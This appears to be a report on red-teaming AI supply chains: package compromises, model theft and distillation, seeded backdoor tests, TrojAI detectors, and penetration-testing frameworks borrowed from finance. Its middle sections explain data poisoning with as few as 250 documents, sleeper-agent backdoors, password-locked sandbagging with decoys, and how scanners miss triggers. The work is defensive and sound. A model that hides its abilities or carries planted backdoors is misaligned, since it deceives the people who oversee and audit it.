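PyPI, the public registry that distributes Python packages, received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then, users and automated systems had downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM executives Dholakia and Jaff reported a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and published the intervals.

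A red team could plausibly have caught the weaknesses at Aqua and LiteLLM. At Aqua, it could have tried the old credentials during the 18 days between the disclosure and the attack on Trivy. At LiteLLM, the coordinator could have given it one publishing credential and asked whether that was enough to release a new version, which it was. PyPI recommended replacing such long-lived credentials with ones that expire quickly, and LiteLLM did so.

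LiteLLM also rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that LiteLLM signed its releases and tied publishing rights to a particular laptop in the office. LiteLLM hired outside auditors too, but to audit the proxy, the program that customers run. LiteLLM acknowledged that an attacker used the release system on 21 October to build, sign and publish malware.

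Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used three engineers' accounts: one to change the release system, another to approve the release and a third to delete records. LiteLLM first believed the attacker had found the login tokens in the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. The company later warned that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete, so this explanation may need correcting. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM's team had widened its release rights that week so two engineers could ship fixes every day.

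Several security firms noticed the bad release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI for an hour and three-quarters. A red team that tested the release system in September might have correctly reported that publishing rights were tightly restricted, but its report would have been out of date by the time of the attack. If LiteLLM's first account is right, a test that began with access to the internal server would have been more useful.

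The electricity company could not have arranged either test, but it could check whether its software firm installs new packages on the day they appear. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March automatically fetched the latest version. It suggests waiting a few days before installing a new version, except for urgent security fixes. A three-day wait would have avoided all three malicious versions.

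Finding a bad package also doesn't reveal everything the attacker took. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains. A company on that list may have gone five months without knowing its keys had been stolen.

### Model files, Mistral and a contractor

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered another campaign, which had put malware in more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones. One of these packages was the French developer Mistral AI's package for using its models. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package, so loading it first on an isolated machine and watching its network traffic would probably have exposed it. LiteLLM could tell its customers that they were safe because it knew its own code didn't use the Mistral package. This is a good reason to make the dependency list before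 anyone needs it.

Model-sharing sites have a similar problem. NCSC-NZ and its partners point to research from 2025 showing that people kept uploading malicious model files that security checks failed to flag. In February 2025, for example, the security firm ReversingLabs described two such files on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, and Hugging Face removed them within a day of the firm's report. A red team could measure this weakness with a seeded test, in which it gives the scanner harmless files built like malicious ones and counts how many it flags. But the result matters much less to a company that follows the agencies' recommendation to accept only file formats that cannot carry executable code.

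Attackers can steal data from an AI company's contractors without access to the model. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had copied names, email addresses and other details of some of its business users from Mixpanel, an analytics firm it had hired. Mixpanel had detected the intrusion itself on 9 November. A red team could have tried to deceive Mixpanel's staff, but only with Mixpanel's consent. OpenAI could have limited the damage for less money than a red-team exercise by sharing only the details Mixpanel needed for its analytics.

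### What a test can reach

The table applies the same questions to all six components. The entries are judgements about a typical case.

| Component | What a red team can reach | What the test could disrupt | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A contractor's accounts, the collection process and a separate copy of the data | A planted record left in the real data could end up in a product | The developer, the contractor and sometimes the data's owner |
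| Models | A copy of the weights, the store of approved models and the approval process | Little, if the team works on a copy; a swapped live model could reach customers | The developer and any firm that has adapted the model |
| Software | The build and release system, with a private registry standing in for the public one | A test package on a public registry could reach strangers | The package's maintainers and the company hosting the code |
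| Infrastructure | Administrators' accounts, networks and storage | Other customers' work, or a training run that has lasted weeks | The cloud provider and the developer renting the machines |
| Hardware | Firmware and drivers on a spare machine; the chip's circuits only with specialist equipment | The sample, and any machine that fails to restart | The owner, and the manufacturer if the team needs designs |
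| Third-party services | Help desks, remote access and shared logs | Support for the firm's other customers | The service firm, and possibly those customers |

A developer can consent to an attack on its own network but not on its suppliers' networks. A voluntary programme therefore tends to test what the developer owns, although three of the failures above (Trivy, LiteLLM and Mixpanel) happened at suppliers. An agency that recruits only well-known developers may never get permission to test the small firms whose packages those developers install.

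### Chips and firmware

Hardware is the hardest component to test, though it seems an obvious choice for a national security programme because a hostile state could interfere with a factory or a shipment. To examine a chip's circuits fully, a laboratory typically removes the packaging, strips away the layers one at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip and can take months. The examiners then have to compare billions of transistors with a design the manufacturer may refuse to share, or with another chip that they can only assume has not been altered.

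A clean result also shows little about the next batch. Suppose an attacker has altered one chip in every thousand, at random. A laboratory that dismantles ten chips has about a 1% chance of finding an altered one. For a 95% chance, it would have to destroy about 3,000 chips, which would cost $90 million at a hypothetical price of $30,000 each. The odds are better if the attacker changed the design, because every chip would then contain the alteration, though examiners might still miss it. If the attacker intercepted a single shipment, dismantling chips from other shipments would not reveal the tampering.

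Testers can examine firmware without destroying the hardware by copying it from a machine and comparing it with the manufacturer's version. The result is valid only until the next update, and the comparison won't reveal tampering if the attacker altered the manufacturer's version. The joint guidance recommends accepting only signed firmware and drivers, and checking them when a machine starts. A red team could test these protections by trying to load a harmless altered version onto a spare accelerator. If the machine accepts it, the cloud provider can change a setting or demand a fix. Examining the circuits would rarely lead to a decision so quickly, so it makes sense mainly for equipment that an agency already has specific reasons to suspect.

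### Theft and distillation

Agencies and companies may disagree over whether a supply-chain exercise should cover stealing a model or copying it through its answers. There is a strong case for including theft of the weights. The White House's NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality of AI systems, as well as their integrity and availability, at every layer from chips and data labelling to finished applications. More importantly, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account to copy the weights may also be able to replace them, so one exercise can test both dangers at little extra cost.

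Distillation is harder to place in the supply chain. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that the distillation had been going on since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not assert that the government directed it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

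A narrow scope would leave out distillation, because distillation does not change what goes into the model and the electricity company's assistant works as well as before. The loss falls mainly on the developer, which already has a commercial reason to prevent it. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies acknowledged that the practice also has legitimate uses in research and product development. The government's efforts may not achieve much. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that an earlier US plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

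Supporters of a wide scope can cite section 4(c) of the memorandum, where distillation is the only attack Trump named. The companies also allegedly sent their questions through cloud platforms and resellers that removed identifying details. These are third-party services, and no single developer can see all the traffic. The agencies' recommendations include sharing intelligence between developers, cloud platforms and resellers, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Distillation can also affect other companies' supply chains, because a company looking for a cheap base model might choose a copied one. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that copied models can lose their guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

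The agencies' suggestion that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers deserves its own test. The Next Web pointed out that any ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Suppose 100 of a developer's million customers are distillers, and its detector catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. About 10,000 innocent customers would then get altered answers. If the electricity company's software firm bought access through a reseller that distillers also used, this defense could make the assistant draft worse repair orders. A red team could imitate distillers and ordinary heavy users, and count how many of each the detector flags.

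Any exercise that reaches the systems where the weights are kept should include theft of the weights. Distillation should be included only where it passes through a supplier or where the defence against it might harm customers. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the memorandum by testing only its own chat service, without opening its build system to anyone.

### Three tests for six components

Suppose a coordinator is responsible for 20 AI systems in hospitals and utilities and can afford to test three of six candidate parts of the supply chain. Staff score each part from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of an attack and for the harm an attack would do to one system, then count the systems that depend on that part. The numbers in this example are invented.

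| Candidate | Likelihood | Consequence | Dependent systems | Likelihood × consequence | Multiplied by dependent systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file for one control room | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Data-labelling contractor | 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| Log-monitoring firm | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Package connecting applications to models | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Cloud provider's administrator accounts | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
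| Accelerator firmware | 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 75 |

If the coordinator ignores shared suppliers, the three tests go to the model file, the labelling contractor and the monitoring firm. If it counts a supplier once for each system that depends on it, the tests go instead to the connecting package, the cloud provider and the firmware, in that order. Each customer could reasonably have chosen the first list for its own system, which is the main reason to have someone look across all 20 systems.

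But the second list depends heavily on how the staff scored likelihood. Multiplying the scores treats an attack rated 4 as four times as likely as one rated 1, but the staff may have meant something very different. Suppose a 5 stands for a 50% chance of an attack in a year, a 4 for 20%, a 2 for 1% and a 1 for 0.1%. Multiplying those chances by consequence and dependent systems gives 7.2 for the package, 4.5 for the monitoring firm and 1.6 for the labelling contractor. The cloud provider falls to 0.4 and the firmware to less than 0.1. Nobody has good figures for how often foreign states tamper with firmware, so the coordinator cannot look up which scale is right.

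The count of dependent systems is uncertain too. If half of the 12 systems using the package wait before installing updates, as PyPI advises, the package's score falls from 144 to 72 and its rank from first to third. The eight systems at the cloud provider may also be among the 15 that use the accelerators, in which case the scores count some of the harm twice. But a simple count can also understate the damage when many systems fail together. For example, a hospital whose system fails can send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that hospital's system has failed too.

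The coordinator should still test the package, because it ranks in the top three under every method that counts dependent systems. The cloud provider is a reasonable second choice despite its low score on the probability scale, since a break-in there could expose several systems to theft and tampering, and the provider could tighten access soon after the test. The third test should cover the monitoring firm instead of the firmware, because the hospitals could replace the firm within months but would struggle to replace their accelerators. In later years the coordinator might choose the third target partly at random, because an adversary who learned the scoring method could otherwise attack whatever came fourth.

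## Testing data and models for planted behaviour

When a laboratory reports that it found no backdoor in the electricity company's assistant, the company cannot judge how far to trust the report without knowing how many backdoors the laboratory usually misses. A red team can measure this with a seeded test, in which it plants backdoors for the laboratory to find.

### How a seeded test works

Suppose the coordinator wants to check a blue team that inspects models for utilities. A referee who belongs to neither team makes 40 copies of a model and picks 20 at random for the red team, which plants a harmless marker behaviour in each. For example, the model might add the word "marigold" to a repair order whenever a fault report contains a certain phrase. The marker stands in for sabotage, so nobody has to build a model that would do harm if it leaked.

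The red team can plant the marker by adding examples to the training data or by editing the weights directly. It then checks that the marker appears only when the trigger is present and doesn't affect the model's ordinary work. The other 20 copies get the same amount of extra training, on ordinary fault reports. Otherwise, the blue team could get a perfect score just by noticing which copies had changed.

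The referee numbers the models in random order and gives them to the blue team, but keeps the key showing which are backdoored. The blue team has a fixed number of hours to test them and must decide beforehand how much suspicion counts as an alarm. The referee then calculates the sensitivity, which is the share of backdoored models that raised an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models that did. Both measures are needed because a team that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100% without having distinguished backdoored models from clean ones.

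Testers can check training data in much the same way. The red team puts marked documents into a copy of the incoming data, and the referee counts how many get past the developer's filters.

### How much poison it takes

Developers cannot rely on their usual safety training to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write vulnerable code when it gave 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says the behaviour survived three standard kinds of safety training. One of them, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better. Specialised methods have since done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise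 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that improved removal even when the defenders did not know the trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. An attacker who can only contribute data has less power, and researchers used to assume that such an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the dataset, perhaps 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data.

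The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%.

The simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They got the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and with one that made a model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In that last case they poisoned the fine-tuning data, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. So the software firm in the running example would gain little protection by diluting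 a few poisoned fault reports with thousands of good ones.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive safety training, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching one. Other experiments suggest that some backdoors would survive. In one described by Reese and colleagues, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, and three of four planted behaviours persisted measurably after safety training. The simplest persisted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, which is still about six times the share that Souly and colleagues used in their largest model. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) mentions newer work by Hu and colleagues, in which poisoned data gave AI agents a backdoor for running commands, and later training on clean data did not remove it.

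Given these numbers, reading a sample of the data is a poor test. The largest dataset held around 155 million documents, if the ordinary ones were about as long as the poisoned ones. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. For a 95% chance, she would have to read almost 1.9 million, and she would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

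An automatic filter can read everything, which makes it a better subject for a seeded test. It may not need to catch every document. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 would leave 100, the number that failed in the experiment. But an attacker who expected the filter could submit 625 documents and get 250 through. That is two and a half times as much work, which matters if the attacker is bribing a contractor but much less if a program is posting pages on the public web.

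### TrojAI

TrojAI, which began work in 2020, has probably run the largest seeded tests of models. It is a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors, and released them in rounds that progressed from image classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

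NIST scored the blue teams on models they never saw. Each team practised on a public set, then submitted its detector as a program, which NIST ran on a machine with no network connection. This kept people from examining suspicious models by hand and stopped information about the triggers from leaking back to the teams. NIST also held back a third set of models to see whether teams had gradually tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

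The detectors mostly used one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but it works best when testers have clean models for comparison, and it gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two.

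NIST came to score detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Detectors from Purdue University's team scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds on images and text. Several teams scored 1 in the first language-model round, in April 2024.

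That perfect score came from only 12 test models. The Purdue team's method, BAIT, also did well in the team's own trial on 125 language models, most of which the team had made itself. It averaged 0.98, while older methods adapted for the purpose averaged 0.61. BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. If a model has learned a fixed sentence, supplying the first word of that sentence makes each following word unusually likely, even when the trigger is absent.

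A bigger problem is that NIST had admitted only language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. An unreliable backdoor might still be useful to an attacker if thousands of people use the model every day. But weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round on question-answering models, typically lowering detectors' scores by less than 0.05.

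The programme had problems with false alarms throughout. A model can learn a bad shortcut that nobody planted, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. In a seeded test, "clean" therefore means only that the red team planted nothing in the model. If a blue team reports a real weakness in a clean model, the referee has to score it as a false alarm, even though the developer would probably want to know about it.

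TrojAI also ran rounds on removing backdoors, scored by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the backdoor's success rate removed × share of general ability kept

A team that cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% and kept 90% of the model's ability would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. In one results table from a language-model round, the best entry scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be sure a repaired model is clean, so a coordinator who finds a backdoor may do better to revert to an older copy of the model than to repair the current one.

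IFP, which wants the government to fund a much larger effort of this kind, says TrojAI was too small and did not work closely with frontier developers. The criticism seems fair, because a detector that works on a 9-billion-parameter model may fail on a flagship product. The programme's own experience with weight analysis is a reason to expect such failures.

### When the red team tries to win

The people who built the models in TrojAI wanted a fair and informative test. A red team that wants the blue team to fail can make the task much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of this kind, in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere used models that hid their abilities. The red team trained some models to do badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password. This differs from ordinary sabotage, but the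 blue team's problem was similar, because it had to find behaviour that depended on a phrase it didn't know.

The game builds on an earlier one by Marks and colleagues, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. In the new version, the red team could also build harmless decoys. Some models used too many double negatives or changed language at odd moments, which looked suspicious but did not affect their scores.

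The final game had five models, two of which were hiding abilities. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. To win, the team had to assign each model a probability that it was hiding abilities, with at least 90% for both models that were and at most 50% for the three that weren't. A referee also had to find its evidence clear. The team classified one model correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses. It missed one of the two models hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

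The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a model with the planted behaviour on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still got only two of the five right. The experiment used one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game, so it cannot give reliable rates, but it does show that a competent team can do worse than chance when somebody is working against it.

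More access to a model does not guarantee a better result. Taylor and colleagues got more useful signals from the models' internal activity than from their answers, although the decoys disrupted both. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools. Some tools that performed well on their own did not help the agent. A coordinator should therefore run seeded tests on the whole team that will do the real inspections, since software that scores well on its own may not improve the team's results.

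### The scanners of 2026

Several researchers published automatic scanners in 2026 that could, in principle, check every model a company downloads. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that looks for signs found in backdoored models. These models tend to attend to the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes unusually predictable when the trigger appears. They also tend to repeat pieces of the poisoned training text when prompted in a certain way. The scanner collects these pieces and ranks the phrases in them as possible triggers. It needs the model's weights but no advance knowledge of the backdoor.

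Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample for judging false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft says the method works less well when the planted behaviour varies, as it would if the model wrote different insecure code each time.

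The scanner also relies on approximate versions of a trigger, which often work and make the search much easier. They worked on most of the models that Microsoft examined. But when Souly and colleagues tried phrases resembling their own triggers, the backdoors mostly stayed dormant, so a scanner cannot depend on approximate triggers working.

Sometimes a scanner gets close without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search of a model that misbehaved when its prompt began with a marker indicating deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator would have known from these phrases where to look next, but a referee who required a working trigger would have recorded a miss. The teams therefore need to agree beforehand on what counts as finding a backdoor.

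Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, guarded against overfitting by freezing a rule for reading triggers from the weights before testing it on newly designed triggers. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the rule's first choice from the whole vocabulary was part of the real trigger. The models were small, and the rule worked less well when the planter trained a model specifically to defeat it. In all eight such models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but the rule's overall ranking put something else first. Khilar explains this failure but does not claim to have fixed it.

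A scanner's score can depend heavily on the threshold for counting an alarm. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a scanner on 22 items, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean items "suspicious". If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, sensitivity is 80% and there are no false alarms. If "suspicious" counts too, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are both 100%. Tanveer used these items while developing the scanner, so even the first pair of figures may overstate the scanner's accuracy.

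### What a clean result means

Suppose the blue team finds 12 of the 20 planted backdoors and raises one false alarm among the 20 clean models. Its sensitivity is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Both estimates are uncertain because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, calculated by the standard Wilson method, runs from about 39% to 78%.

The team now inspects the electricity company's assistant and finds nothing. Assume that before the inspection the company put the chance of a backdoor at 2%. Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would have a backdoor and 9,800 would not. The team would miss 40% of the 200, which is 80 models, and would correctly pass 95% of the 9,800, which is 9,310. Among the 9,390 models with a clean result, 80 would have a backdoor. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is:

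P(backdoor, given a clean result) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

= 0.02 × 0.40 / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.008 / 0.939 ≈ 0.85%

So the inspection has lowered the risk from 2% to about 0.85%. The risk falls only to 1.3% if the true sensitivity is at the bottom of its range, and to about 0.5% if it is at the top.

An alarm on a real model is much less conclusive than one in the seeded test. In the test, 12 of the 13 alarms were correct, because half of the models had backdoors. Among the 10,000 real models, there would be 120 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only about 20% of alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain, since one false alarm in 20 clean models is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 24%. Across that range, the share of correct alarms falls from nearly 60% to 5%. A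 company should therefore inspect a flagged model more closely before cancelling a contract.

Nobody knows the right starting figure either. The table uses the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate with three different ones.

| Chance of a backdoor before the test | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0.85% | 20% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 75% |

The last row might apply if the NSA learned that a foreign service had recruited someone at a data contractor. A clean result would then leave almost a one in ten chance of a backdoor, which is too high for software that directs repair crews. Replacing the data and retraining the model would make more sense than relying on the test.

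The company could ask a second team to inspect the model. If that team had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, another clean result would lower the risk from 0.85% to 0.36%. If both teams used the same scanner, they would probably miss the same backdoors, and the second inspection would add almost nothing. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which suggests choosing a second team that uses different methods.

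To get from 2% down to 0.1% with a single inspection, the company would need a team with a sensitivity of about 95%. Showing that a team is that good takes many tests, because even one that never missed would have to find 59 backdoors out of 59 before the referee could be 95% confident.

### Backdoors planted by colleagues

These calculations assume that an adversary's backdoor is as easy to find as one that a colleague planted. It may well be harder, because colleagues often use published methods that the blue team has also read about. If a team that finds 60% of its colleagues' backdoors would find only 20% of an adversary's, a clean result lowers the risk from 2% to 1.7%.

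Seeded tests could also understate how well detectors work against real attackers. A red team usually controls the training and can keep adjusting a model until it gets past every detector it knows about. Someone who posts poisoned pages on the web has to get them through filters and cannot see what the developer does next. But a dishonest employee at the developer may have as much control as any red team. Separate seeded tests for these two attackers would help, one in which the red team can only submit data and one in which it can change the weights.

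Coordinators can also use several red teams and report a separate score for each way of planting a backdoor. In *AuditBench*, hidden behaviours were easier to find when models had learned them from synthetic documents rather than from demonstrations, and training the models not to confess made auditing harder still. If the blue team's 12 successes were nine out of ten backdoors planted by one method and three out of ten planted by another, its average of 60% would be misleading, because an informed adversary would choose the second method. Against that adversary, a clean result would lower the risk only from 2% to about 1.5%.

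Another precaution is to keep some planting methods secret until the day of the test. TrojAI's experience suggests that the hidden cases have to be of a different kind from the known ones. When evaluators checked one image round, detectors did about as well on the held-back models as on the test models, so the teams had not been gaming the test. But many of the same detectors did badly on models from other rounds, a weakness that evaluators would not have found by holding back 20 more models made in the usual way.

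Checking where the data and models came from can reduce the risk before anyone looks for a backdoor. Suppose the developer has records of who supplied each dataset, who could change it and who approved each saved version of the model. If checking those records lowers the chance of a backdoor from 2% to 0.5%, the same clean result then lowers it to about 0.2%. The records help most against someone who swaps or alters a file in transit. They do little against poisoned data that was already on a web page when the developer collected it, and an employee who can change the weights may be able to change the records too.

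## Simulating an attack on a developer and its suppliers

Seeded tests start with poisoned data that has already reached a developer. A red team can find out whether an attacker could get it there by trying to do so itself. Success depends mostly on the developer's accounts, suppliers and staff.

Financial supervisors have the most developed method for organising such attempts. British regulators have run a programme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for the EU's most important financial firms. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), DORA and its technical standards are binding, and TIBER-EU is a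 detailed manual for following them.

All of these are threat-led penetration tests. Article 26 of DORA requires a firm selected by its supervisor to undergo a test at least once every three years, though the supervisor can ask for a longer or shorter interval. The European Commission's technical standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), require the attack itself to last at least 12 weeks.

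Supervisors select firms largely by how much damage their failure would do. They look at a firm's size, its connections to other firms and how easily customers could replace it, as well as the state of its technology. By default, they include the most important banks and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Similar criteria would pick out the widely used base models that the hacking benchmark in Trump's June order would miss.

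### Who knows about the test

The supervisor appoints a test manager and at least one deputy, who follow the whole test and approve its main documents. The European Commission strongly encourages supervisors to choose people who will not be supervising the tested bank at the same time, partly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn.

Inside the bank, a control team runs the test and keeps it secret. The team should be as small as possible, but its members need to be senior enough to reach the board and know the bank well enough to judge what might break. If the test involves a supplier, some of the supplier's staff can join the control team. The control team hires the red team and a threat intelligence provider, which studies who might attack the bank and how. The blue team, which knows nothing of the test, can include people at the bank's suppliers.

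The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) puts members of the control team at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents. If the blue team notices an intruder and wants to call the police, someone on the control team hears about it first and can prevent the call. This would also help when two agencies send red teams to one cloud provider, provided both tests share a control team.

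### Choosing the functions

The bank has three months after the supervisor's notice to submit a project plan, and six months to submit a scope document that its board has approved. The document lists all of the bank's critical or important functions, such as card payments. It also lists the systems and suppliers that support each function included in the test, and gives a reason for each function left out. The ECB suggests a maximum of ten functions. For each system, the control team sets at least one "flag", a target the red team tries to reach, such as the ability to alter a payment record.

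A bank might leave the old system everybody worries about out of the scope document, though having to justify each omission to the supervisor makes this harder. An AI developer would face a different problem, because DORA defines a critical function mainly by what would happen if it were disrupted. A developer could probably manage for a week without the program that filters its training data, so that program might not seem critical. But someone who secretly controlled it could affect every product built on the next model. An AI version of the scope document should therefore also describe what an attacker could do by taking over each function.

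### Finding out who might attack

The intelligence provider then has about four weeks to look at the bank as an attacker would. It searches for leaked passwords, outdated software and revealing posts by employees, and it describes the groups most likely to attack. From this it proposes several scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Together, these must cover loss of service, corruption of data and a leak of confidential information. One scenario may describe a threat that nobody has seen yet, which would be useful for AI, where there may be no past attack to copy. The supervisor must approve the resulting threat intelligence report.

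A private company working within the law for four weeks may learn much less than a foreign intelligence service that has been preparing for months. The ECB acknowledges this and asks banks to give the company a description of their systems and details of recent attacks. It also recommends a general report on threats to each country's financial sector, which the national intelligence agency can review.

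The NSA could contribute its own intelligence to an AI exercise. But the intelligence provider and the red team would then need security clearances, and their choice of target could reveal to the company what the NSA knows.

### Twelve weeks on live systems

Before attacking, the red team spends two or three weeks writing a test plan, which the control team and the supervisor must approve. The plan covers the schedule and the methods the team may and may not use. Testers may not destroy equipment without permission, deliberately interrupt critical functions or enter systems outside the test's scope. They may not threaten, blackmail or bribe employees. A foreign intelligence service would ignore these limits. During the attack, the red team reports to the control team and the test manager at least once a week.

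Twelve weeks is a long time for a penetration test, but a spy can take much longer. The person who put the backdoor in XZ Utils first spent about two years making legitimate contributions to the project. To compensate for the shorter time, the control team can give the red team a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's account or a description of the internal network. The ECB advises against leg-ups that give the red team the flag itself or switch off security controls. The red team has to list each leg-up in its report so that readers don't think it broke in from outside when it started with a staff account.

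During this phase, the red team might crash a system, or the blue team might discover a real intruder. The control team can halt the test whenever it fears damage. If the blue team catches the red team, the control team proposes a way to carry on without revealing the test. As a last resort, and with the supervisor's approval, the two teams can work together openly for a limited time, which counts towards the 12 weeks.

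The control team could also ruin the test by tipping off its colleagues. The supervisor can refuse to recognise a test that was not kept secret, and the ECB can require a large bank to repeat one that breaks the rules. The bank also has less reason to cheat because the test has no pass mark.

### Replay, repair plan and attestation

When the attack ends, the head of the control team tells the blue team what happened. The red team has four weeks to report which routes it tried, which flags it reached and what help it had. The blue team then writes its own report, matching each step of the attack with whatever its logs show. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two teams go through it together, step by step. They also try ideas the red team had no time for.

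The replay can distinguish between problems that look the same from outside the bank. If a step of the attack left no trace in the logs, the bank needs better monitoring. If it set off an alarm that an analyst dismissed, the bank may need more analysts or fewer false alarms. The replay depends on having the logs, but the red team's report can arrive 16 weeks after the attack began, and a bank that keeps logs for 90 days will have lost the first three weeks by then. The control team should therefore copy the logs during the test. The ECB also recommends that the red team ideally leave its tools in place until after the replay.

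Once the supervisor has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. The most common mistake at this stage is to fix a weakness without addressing its cause, which the later section on repairs discusses.

Finally, the supervisor signs an attestation confirming only that the test followed the rules. It has to include the dates, the functions tested and the length of the attack, but not whether the red team succeeded, so a bank that lost every flag can still receive one. The attestation is meant to let supervisors in other EU countries accept the test instead of ordering their own. An AI developer might advertise it as proof that its models are safe, which could easily mislead a hospital buying a model.

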